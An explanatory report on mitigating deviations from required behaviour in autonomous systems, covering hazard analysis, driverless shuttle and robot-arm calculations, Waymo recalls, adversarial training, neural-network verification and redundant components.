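# Mitigating deviations from required behaviour in autonomous systems: design and runtime options

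## What is a deviation from required behaviour, and what does it mean to mitigate one?

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, the glossary of an online guide to the safety of robots and autonomous systems, defines an autonomous system as a machine that can make decisions free from human control. Examples include driverless shuttles, drones, factory robots and insulin pumps that set their own dose. York's engineers use the term mostly for machines that work in open surroundings, choose among a very large range of options and face real uncertainty about what is going on. That leaves out much ordinary automation. They would hesitate, for example, to apply the term to a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils.

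Required behaviour is what an autonomous system must do, and must not do, to be acceptably safe in its intended use. A deviation is any departure from it, so required behaviour has to be defined before anyone can identify a deviation. In *1. Defining required behaviour*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy makes this definition the first task of safety work.

Required behaviour includes more than the requirements engineers write down. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, warn that a system can satisfy every safety requirement its developers identified and still do something else hazardous under certain conditions. That is also a deviation, although no test against the written specification would reveal it.

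### A shuttle that needs 17.5 metres

Take a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a street where people walk. When somebody steps into its path, the sensors and software need 0.5 s to respond, and the brakes then slow the vehicle at 4 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second the shuttle covers 0.5*v* metres before the brakes bite and *v*²/(2 × 4) metres while they work, so its stopping distance is

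0.5*v* + *v*²/8.

At 10 m/s this comes to 5 m plus 12.5 m, or 17.5 m. The shuttle's required behaviour therefore includes detecting a person in its path at least 17.5 m away and braking at once.

Suppose it instead detects a pedestrian at 15 m. It travels 5 m before braking starts, and over the remaining 10 m its speed falls from 10 m/s to √(100 − 2 × 4 × 10), about 4.5 m/s. Detecting the pedestrian 2.5 m too late causes a collision at nearly half the original speed, because most of the slowing happens in the last few metres.

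Safety engineers distinguish a deviation from a hazard because some deviations, such as late detection on an empty street, harm nobody. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable, such as a shuttle closing on a pedestrian with less than its stopping distance left. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity; the University of York multiplies the two.

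Mitigation is any measure that makes a deviation less likely, keeps it from causing harm, or makes the harm smaller. A better camera would make late detection rarer. A separate proximity sensor wired to the brakes could stop the shuttle even when the camera is late, and a soft front would lessen the injury if both failed. Reducing the speed to 5 m/s would also cut the stopping distance to about 5.6 m, so the same detection at 15 m would leave more than 9 m to spare.

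The aim of mitigation, according to the University of York's *3.2 Mitigating potential deviations*, is to "manage potential sources of deviation to ensure they do not result in unsafe behaviour." Engineers may therefore leave a deviation in place if they can show that it stays harmless, and some residual risk remains after every measure. Whether a mitigation is adequate depends on the nature of the deviation, and York asks engineers to link each mitigation to the safety analysis of the whole system.

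### Where deviations start

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* divides an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and infrastructure. A deviation can start in any of them.

Sensing fails when the raw signal is poor. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. Strong sunlight at a low angle to the road interferes with the cameras, and the shuttle may then drive too close to pedestrians. A failure of understanding occurs when the machine receives the signal but misinterprets it. ISO (2022), the international standards body, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

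A deviation can arise in deciding, as when an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar but doesn't change the infusion rate. It can also arise in acting, when a correct command fails to have its effect. For example, a robot brakes on a wet floor, its wheels slip, and it strikes an obstacle faster than its designers expected. If a wet road halved the shuttle's braking to 2 m/s², it would need 30 m to stop instead of 17.5 m, even with all its sensors and software working correctly. Finally, a deviation can arise in infrastructure, the outside support on which the machine relies. Severe weather can blow a drone out of contact with its base station and out to sea, where its usual landing may no longer be appropriate.

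Hawkins and colleagues distinguish understanding from deciding by whether the machine is choosing an action. Registering an object ahead is understanding, and choosing whether to slow down or steer around it is deciding. To find the dangerous combinations, they compare what is really there with what the machine has registered, then consider each option open to it. A robot that has registered an object in its path can carry on, slow down, go round or stop. If it has missed the object, going round is no longer an option because nothing prompts a change of course, and carrying on ends in a collision.

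The same exercise also reveals hazards from excessive caution. A car that waits at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist may be hit by the vehicle behind. Hawkins and colleagues rate this as less severe than striking a real cyclist, but it is still a deviation. It matters for mitigation because many safety measures work by making the machine stop.

### Three origins, and why they need different measures

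An engineer who knows where a deviation starts knows which part to examine. The choice of remedy depends more on the cause, which can be a broken part, a working part that was not good enough for the situation, or a wrong or missing requirement.

ISO 26262 is a series of standards that ISO (2018) adapted from the more general IEC 61508 to address failures in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It covers both random and systematic failures. A random failure, such as a sensor burning out, has a physical cause and a rate that engineers can estimate statistically. A systematic failure, such as a software bug or a badly fitted connector, has been there since somebody wrote the code or installed the part. In both cases the vehicle departs from what its designers intended, and ISO assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part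 3* (2018) explicitly excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers that omitted case, in which a vehicle behaves dangerously although it has no faults. It centres on the combination of a performance insufficiency and a triggering condition. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a part can do, such as a sensor's range or a computer's speed. A triggering condition is a specific feature of the situation that makes this limit lead to dangerous behaviour. For the shuttle's camera, the insufficiency is a weakness against glare, and the triggering condition is low sun. ISO considers this kind of problem particularly relevant to machine learning. A learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as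 rules, can run exactly as built and still misread a scene unlike those in its data.

Requirements can also be at fault. ISO's examples include a cruise control that drives too close to the car in front because its specification of following distance is incomplete, and a vehicle that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in the specification. An example from Hawkins and colleagues applies to the shuttle, whose developers must describe its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and situations in which it is meant to run autonomously. If their description of a pedestrianised area mentions only "people", it may miss differences between children and adults that matter for safety.

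Autonomy makes such gaps more likely. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) attributes this to goals that nobody can fully define. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in countless details, which an autonomous vehicle has to fill in itself. Learned components add another difficulty, because their behaviour derives from data and traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit them well, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins caution in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*.

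The standards do not divide the ground quite so neatly. ISO 21448 covers insufficient specifications as well as insufficient performance, so two standards share three origins. York's glossary, for its part, counts a flaw in the specification as a systematic failure, which would put it beside the software bug. ISO concedes that one could read all the problems in ISO 21448 as systematic faults, and keeps them apart because they call for different measures. (Deliberate attacks fall outside ISO 21448 altogether, while misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee falls within it.)

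The shuttle example shows why that practical reason is a good one. If the shuttle hit a child because its only camera had a loose cable, a second camera of the same model would very probably have prevented the collision. If low sun blinded the camera, a second one pointing the same way would have been blinded at the same moment; Hawkins and colleagues stress that identical components share their limitations. And if the developers had required the shuttle to detect only adults, both cameras could have worked perfectly and met the specification, and the shuttle could still have hit the child.

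### The order of preference

Safety engineers customarily try remedies in a set order. *System Safety Engineering*, from the US Department of Defense (DoD), describes the discipline as identifying hazards and eliminating them, or reducing the risk where elimination is impossible. An older edition of the department's military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882C*, lists the steps in order as designing for minimum risk, incorporating safety devices, providing warning devices, and developing procedures and training. The later edition E, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, ranks the measures by decreasing effectiveness and splits the design step in two, placing the choice of a design without the hazard ahead of changing a design to reduce the risk.

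A fenced track with a footbridge could remove the hazard to pedestrians in front of the shuttle, and a top speed of 5 m/s could reduce it. An automatic brake that works independently of the main software would be a guard, and a bell would be a warning.

The ranking reflects how much has to go right each time. Once the fence and footbridge are up, nobody has to detect anything. The guard has to notice the pedestrian and act every time, and the bell works only if a person hears it, understands it and moves. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* lists human error as a weakness of both warnings and procedures, and adds staff turnover for procedures. It also reports a rule that, without a specific waiver, written or other warnings may not be the only measure against hazards in the two most severe categories. Warnings and procedures are weaker still on an autonomous system, since there may be no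 operator to warn. However, a fenced track costs far more than a bell, and the military standard applies the ranking within limits of cost, schedule and performance.

The order corresponds fairly well to the split between design time and runtime. Removing or reducing a hazard is a design-time measure, completed before the shuttle carries passengers. Guards and warnings are runtime measures because, although engineers build them in advance, they act only in operation, once something has begun to go wrong. Restricting the operating domain is both, because developers set the limits at design time and the shuttle or its supervisor has to recognise at runtime that a limit is near.

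According to Hawkins and colleagues, a mitigation can be a design change, a limit on the operating concept or an additional safety requirement. They require developers to repeat the hazard analysis (the systematic search for what could go wrong) after a design change, because the change may have introduced new failures. They also ask for a justification that each mitigation is sufficient. This justification becomes part of the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its use.

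Design options include fault tolerance and robustness. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct despite faults inside the system, concentrating on failures that analysts have anticipated and can write checks for. A robust system also provides correct service during events in its surroundings that nobody specifically foresaw. Designers usually seek robustness by adding extra components, which must differ from one another to be useful.

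A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system or its surroundings stay within stated bounds, and it can help with either kind of problem. Hawkins and colleagues regard setting those bounds correctly as one of the biggest challenges. This is hardest when requirements are missing, because a danger that the developers left out of the specification will probably be missing from the monitor's bounds too.

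Detecting a deviation does not correct it, so a monitor needs a response to trigger. A backup controller that is simpler and easier to verify than the main one can take over, or a person can take control. If the vehicle cannot finish its trip, it can move to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state such as being parked off the carriageway. A safety filter acts on individual commands between the controller and the machine, passing safe ones unchanged and altering or replacing unsafe ones. None of these measures covers every kind of deviation.

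| Mitigation | Deviations it can address | Deviations it cannot address |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Those that analysts find before deployment, whatever their origin | Those that nobody foresaw, or that the change itself introduces |
| Add an identical component | Random breakage of one copy | Weaknesses that both copies share; wrong requirements |
| Add a different type of component | Breakage, and weaknesses peculiar to one type | Weaknesses common to both types; a wrong requirement that both meet |
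| Restrict the operating domain | Known weaknesses tied to a recognisable place or condition | Breakage in good conditions; conditions that the system fails to recognise |
| Runtime monitor with backup controller | Departures from the stated bounds that leave time to recover | Dangers inside the bounds; failed brakes or steering that both controllers need |
| Safety filter | Unsafe commands, whatever their cause | Objects missing from the data the filter relies on; brakes that do not obey |
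| Minimal risk condition | Detected problems that prevent the system from continuing | Undetected problems; places where stopping is itself dangerous |
| Warning or handover to a person | Slow deviations that an attentive person can see and correct | Deviations faster than a person can react to |

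## Which deviations can be removed by changing the design?

Engineers can only change a design to remove deviations they have found, so they search for deviations first. Analysts start before the parts are chosen, by asking how each of the machine's functions could go wrong, and later ask how the chosen parts could fail.

### Searching with guidewords

The early search is often a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts take one element of the design at a time, apply a fixed list of guidewords such as "more" or "less", and ask what each word would mean for that element. In a chemical plant, "more" might mean too much flow through a pipe. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the deviations of a perception component are subtler. They suggest how to interpret five traditional guidewords and add two new ones, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible".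 The table applies all seven to the shuttle's pedestrian detector.

| Guideword | Deviation | What the shuttle might do |
|---|---|---|
| More | Detects several objects where there is one | Brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist |
| Less | Detects fewer objects than are present | Avoid one child and hit the child beside her |
| As well as | Classifies an extra area as navigable | Drive onto the footpath |
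| Part of | Detects only part of an object | Leave room for a man but not for the pram he is pushing |
| Other than | Classifies an object as something else | Treat a person standing still as a post that will never move |
| Intermittent | Detects an object in some images and not in others | Start braking late |
| Erroneous but credible | Reports something wrong but believable | Place a pedestrian at 20 m who is really at 15 m |

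Analysts then keep the deviations that could lead to a hazardous outcome. "Erroneous but credible" deserves particular attention because simple checks rarely catch it. Software can easily reject a blank image or a negative distance, but an incorrect reading of 20 m could pass because it is an ordinary distance for a pedestrian.

When detection is intermittent, missing a pedestrian in a single image can cause a collision. Suppose the camera delivers ten images a second and the software brakes only after it has detected a pedestrian in three consecutive images. The shuttle's 0.5 s response time already includes this delay. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the third image, the count starts again and braking begins 0.3 s late, after the shuttle has travelled another 3 m. A pedestrian first detected at exactly 17.5 m is then 9.5 m away when braking begins, and the shuttle hits them at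 √(100 − 2 × 4 × 9.5), or about 4.9 m/s.

When the parts are known, engineers can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part, they list the ways it can fail, the cause of each failure, and its effects on the subsystem and the whole machine. For the shuttle's camera, they would list glare from low sun as a cause, a misjudged distance to the footpath as the effect on the software, and driving too close to pedestrians as the effect on the vehicle. FMEA traditionally deals with parts that break, but Hawkins and colleagues also ask analysts to consider each part's known limitations and the conditions that degrade its performance, so the analysis includes glare even though the camera is working properly.

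FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it can miss an accident that only happens if two of them occur. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with fault tree analysis, which starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

### Choosing a change, and checking it

All three forms of mitigation that Hawkins and colleagues allow could apply to the camera. Engineers could add a different type of sensor, keep the shuttle from running when the sun is low, or set a new safety requirement for the developers of the perception software to meet, such as a maximum error in the measured distance to the footpath under strong light from any angle. Where the existing design is already sufficient, engineers have to record why.

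In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, distinguishes three levels at which these changes act. Work on an individual computation, such as a route planner, mostly prevents faults. Work on the surrounding architecture, such as adding a sanity check on the planned route, mostly helps the system tolerate them. Work on the whole platform concerns its requirements. Retraining the shuttle's detector would change a computation, but it would not correct a requirement that left out children.

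The intermittent detector shows why engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis after every design change. One remedy is to brake after three detections in any five images instead of three in a row. A single missed image then delays braking by 0.1 s instead of 0.3 s, and engineers can compensate for the remaining metre by requiring detection at 18.5 m.

When the analysts return to the guideword "more", however, they find a new problem. Suppose the detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in one image out of ten, independently of the other images. The chance of a false alarm within a given run of five images rises from 0.28% under the old rule to 0.86% under the new one. The redesign has roughly tripled the rate of needless emergency braking, which can also injure standing passengers.

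Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had this kind of problem on real roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's description of the defect mentions features meant to stop its cars holding up buses, including school buses. Making way for a bus is usually sensible, but near a stopped school bus it conflicts with the duty to wait. Waymo issued a software update in late 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations the regulator is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

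A second Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It says this happened because the car either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the zone. The first cause is a deviation in deciding and the second a deviation in understanding, so a better detector would fix only the second. Waymo began installing software to detect and avoid such zones on 16 June 2026 (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

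Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It has withdrawn its cars from freeways nationwide while it works on a remedy, much as it tightened its weather limits in the spring after cars drove into standing water, according to NHTSA. The June update did not eliminate such incidents, but the counts don't include the distance driven, so they can't show whether it made them rarer.

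### One hazard, two designs: a robot arm near people

An industrial robot arm can hit someone who reaches into its workspace. A fence would prevent this, but it would also keep a person and a robot from working on the same part. Engineers can instead make the arm incapable of hitting hard enough to injure (power and force limiting), or make it slow down and stop as a person approaches (speed and separation monitoring).

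Power and force limiting starts from what a human body can tolerate. A simple model treats the struck body part as a mass *m*<sub>H</sub> on a spring of stiffness *k*, and the moving arm as a mass *m*<sub>R</sub>. When the arm arrives at speed *v*, the energy of the impact compresses the spring until

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), where *μ* = 1/(1/*m*<sub>H</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>R</sub>).

The peak force is therefore *F* = *v*√(*μk*), and the highest permissible speed is the force limit divided by √(*μk*).

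ISO's 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, includes a model of this type and limits for different parts of the body. For the chest, it uses a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a limit of 280 N for a brief impact. If the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, *μ* is 8 kg and the arm may move at up to 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. An arm with half that effective mass could move at 0.84 m/s. Soft padding also helps because it lowers the stiffness of the contact.

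Being trapped is worse than being struck, because the person cannot move away. The force limit for a chest pinned against a table is 140 N, half the limit for a blow. Slow movement alone does not ensure that the arm stays below this limit, so the arm has to limit its motor force or detect the contact and release. Even a light, slow arm can cut somebody if it holds a knife, because the blade applies the same force to a much smaller area.

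Speed and separation monitoring allows the arm to move fast while nobody is near. The arm has to begin stopping when the distance to the nearest person falls to the protective separation distance, for which ISO/TS 15066 gives the formula

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>.

*S*<sub>h</sub> is the distance the person covers until the robot arm has stopped. *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot arm travels before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is how far it travels while braking. *C* allows for how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

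Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to stop. If the system does not measure the person's speed, engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. In the 0.4 s before the arm stops, the person covers 0.64 m, and the arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.20 m for the last three terms together gives a protective distance of 1.09 m. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.51 m, so slowing in stages lets a person come closer without stopping the work.

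Most of the 1.09 m comes from the person's walking, and the engineer cannot change how fast the person walks. A faster reaction shortens the distance more than a small cut in the arm's travel, because every tenth of a second saved removes 16 cm of walking and, at full speed, another 10 cm of arm movement.

Power and force limiting belongs at the top of the order of preference, while speed and separation monitoring corresponds to a guard. If the sensor that detects people fails unnoticed, a fast arm that relies on separation can strike someone hard, but a force-limited arm still cannot. But force limits keep the arm light and slow even when nobody is in the room. Engineers can combine the two by running the arm at full speed when the workspace is empty and at a force-limited speed when somebody comes near.

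The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the provisions of ISO/TS 15066 on both methods. It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because whether contact is harmless depends on the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings as well as the arm.

### Changing a component that learned its behaviour

Engineers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by finding the responsible lines and rewriting them. No line of code in a neural network specifies how to recognise a pedestrian, so engineers change the network's behaviour by changing the training data or the quantity that training minimises.

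Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[*L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), *y*)],

where *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer and *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> the network. An average gives little weight to rare cases. If one training image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user can still have an excellent average. Engineers can collect more such images or count each one more heavily. Counting each a hundred times raises their share of the total weight from 0.01% to about 1%. This works only for rare cases that somebody has thought of, which again makes the hazard analysis decisive.

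Small disturbances of the input are another weakness. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training against the worst such change:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*)].

The inner maximization finds the disturbance *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the network to reduce the loss under that disturbance. In practice, the training program starts from a slightly altered image, changes the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the loss, keeps the total change within *ε*, and then updates the network on the result. With seven steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

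Madry and colleagues tested robust training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Robust training raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.8% but lowered it on unaltered images to 87.3%. The error rate on unaltered images therefore rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, which is a serious drawback for a system that processes far more unaltered images than attacked ones.

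Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial task in which it is unavoidable. One feature of the input gives the right answer with probability *p* and is hard to disturb, while many other features each carry a weak hint and are easy to disturb. To be very accurate, a classifier must use the weak hints, but an attacker can reverse them all. If the classifier's ordinary error is at most *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.95 and an ordinary error of 1%, accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

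Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections do not fit this pattern. In the collections they measured, images of different classes were too far apart for the disturbances to close the gap. They concluded that a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and that the training methods are at fault. Later results partly support them. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and nearly 94% on unaltered ones, using much larger networks and large numbers of artificially generated training images. The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk, but training takes much more computation.

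For the shuttle, the choice of disturbance matters more than this dispute. Low sun changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 levels, so training a network against tiny changes may not help it handle glare. Engineers would have to let *δ* range over realistic patterns of glare, rain and dirt, and they would still miss some conditions. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore sets an objective that the surrounding architecture should tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training data.

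### Proving what a network will do

Testing a network checks one input at a time. Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a region, such as every speed between two limits.

An engineer wants to prove that a tiny network's output always exceeds 0.5. The network takes one input *x* between 0 and 3, computes *h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 1) and *h*₂ = max(0, 2 − *x*), and outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂. The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 2, so the method gives a range of 0 to 4 for their sum. This doesn't prove the claim, because the range includes values below 0.5. The range is too wide because it allows for *h*₁ and *h*₂ both being 0, which never happens.

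Splitting the region at the points where the units switch on or off solves the problem. For *x* below 1, *h*₁ is 0 and the output is 2 − *x*, which is more than 1. Between 1 and 2, both units are active and the output is exactly 1. Above 2, the output is *x* − 1, which is also more than 1, so the property holds everywhere. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with *n* units may have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units.

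The classic test used networks of that size from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or advises that there is no conflict and no turn is needed. The experimental version replaced a very large lookup table with 45 neural networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of these networks with a method that splits a unit into its two cases only when the proof requires it. One property was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Some proofs took many hours.

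Verifiers have since become much faster. By 2025 the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, used the ACAS Xu networks as a standard benchmark, with a time limit of minutes per question. It also included image classifiers with millions of parameters. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN compute linear bounds on a network's output using graphics processors, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

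The proofs for large image networks cover much less than those for ACAS Xu. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can define a region such as "every aircraft closer than this and approaching". Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so verifiers take one photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. For the shuttle, each proof would cover one pedestrian in one street at one moment, and the developers would repeat it for as many photographs as they have the resources to check.

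Even a proof over physical quantities assumes the inputs are right. If a sensor places the other aircraft 2 km further away than it is, the network may give exactly the advice the verifier proved it would give, and the aircraft may still collide. A proof about single outputs also does not show whether a sequence of advisories will keep the aircraft apart over the next minute, because that depends on how the aircraft respond. Many proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the onboard computer rounds its numbers. Verification can therefore remove a deviation in how a component decides, provided somebody has stated the right property, but it cannot correct faulty sensing or supply a missing requirement.

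### A stop signal that the car did not retain

In November 2026 Waymo recalled the software of its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because of a deviation that a better detector alone would not have removed. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the crash, based on Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped completely at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

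The car had recognised both the officer and the signal. TecnoAndroid concludes that it kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the same interpretation of the filing. On that reading, the guideword "intermittent" describes the start of the deviation, when the officer dropped out of view. The dangerous step came at the decision stage, where the absence of a visible stop signal had the same effect as permission to go. A human driver knows that an officer's order still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer.

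Waymo says its update is meant to strengthen how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control. One redesign that would fit the crash is to store the officer's stop order and hold the car until the officer waves it on. This would be safer than cancelling the order with a timer, because a 12 m bus crossing at 3 m/s hides the officer for about 4 s, and a queue of traffic hides him for much longer.

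Going through the guidewords again shows that this change could introduce new deviations. If the officer leaves without signalling to that car, or the software mistakes a passer-by's wave for an order, the car would block the intersection indefinitely. The developers would need a further requirement for when an order lapses, for example once the car has a clear view of where the officer stood and nobody is directing traffic.

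AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September, and The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished on 6 November. Cars already in service on the day of the crash therefore ran without the correction for four to six months afterwards. The Straits Times dates the recall filing to 19 November. The filing was delayed partly because Waymo and the regulator had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

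## Do redundant and diverse components help when they are learned from data?

Unlike a design change, a second component may also catch deviations that nobody found beforehand, as long as it works when the first one fails. The benefit depends on how engineers combine the components and how often both fail together.

### Three ways to combine components

Decades ago, software engineers developed three standard arrangements in which several programs do the same job and an adjudicator determines which result the system uses.

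| Arrangement | Path from input to output | What the adjudicator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | Input → program A → acceptance test → output. If the test fails: restore the saved state → program B → same test | What an acceptable answer looks like |
| N-version programming | Input → programs A, B and C in parallel → voter → majority answer | When two answers count as the same |
| N-self-checking software | Input → pair A/B and pair C/D in parallel, each comparing its own two answers → switch → answer of the first pair that agrees | Which pairs agree internally |

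A recovery block works well when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. But if the shuttle's pedestrian detector reports an empty road, an acceptance test would have to look for pedestrians itself. A recovery block also adds delay, because program B starts only after A has failed. If B takes 0.2 s, the shuttle travels another 2 m at 10 m/s.

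A voter must match up the components' answers, though it needs no independent reference for the right one. Suppose a camera network reports a pedestrian at 15 m, and a second network, using lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), reports one at 16 m. The voter must determine whether these are the same person. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) match two detections if they have the same class and the overlap between their boxes in the image is at least half of the total area the boxes cover.

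The Airbus A310 used something close to a single self-checking pair. According to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), two programs on different microprocessors controlled its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement, which turned the signals red whenever two programs disagreed.

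A voter and a self-checking pair will both accept a wrong answer if their programs all produce it. A good acceptance test might reject the answer, but if program B makes the same mistake, the system has no correct answer to fall back on.

### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose the shuttle has two pedestrian detectors and each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

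Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as dirt on a window that both sensors look through. The probability of a joint miss becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. This is some fifty times worse than independence would give, though still about twenty times better than one detector alone.

Nearly all of that total comes from the first term. A third detector that shares the common cause would hardly lower it, while halving the share of misses with a common cause would halve it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for such causes at every design stage and reflect them in the safety requirements.

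The calculation also assumes that the shuttle brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian. Suppose that each detector raises a false alarm on 1 trip in 1,000 and, for now, that these alarms have no common causes.

| The shuttle brakes when | Pedestrians missed | Trips with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only detector fires | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two fires | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
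| Both of two fire | About 2 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three fire | About 3 in 1,000,000 | At most 3 in 1,000,000 |

Braking when either detector fires doubles false interventions, where the shuttle brakes unnecessarily. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates these but doubles missed interventions, where the shuttle should brake but doesn't. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both but requires a third detector. However, if 5% of misses have a cause common to all three detectors, the shuttle again misses about 5 pedestrians in 100,000.

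### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether ordinary programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the experimenters ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

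The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. With those failure rates, independence would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more versions failed. There were 1,255. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

*z* = (*K* − *nP*)/√(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *K* is the observed number of multiple failures, *n* the number of inputs and *P* the probability of a multiple failure under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and they obtained 100.51.

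Some of the overlaps were extreme. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one version from Irvine failed on all of them. Several programmers had overlooked that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180°, as well as when it is zero. Four others had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification.

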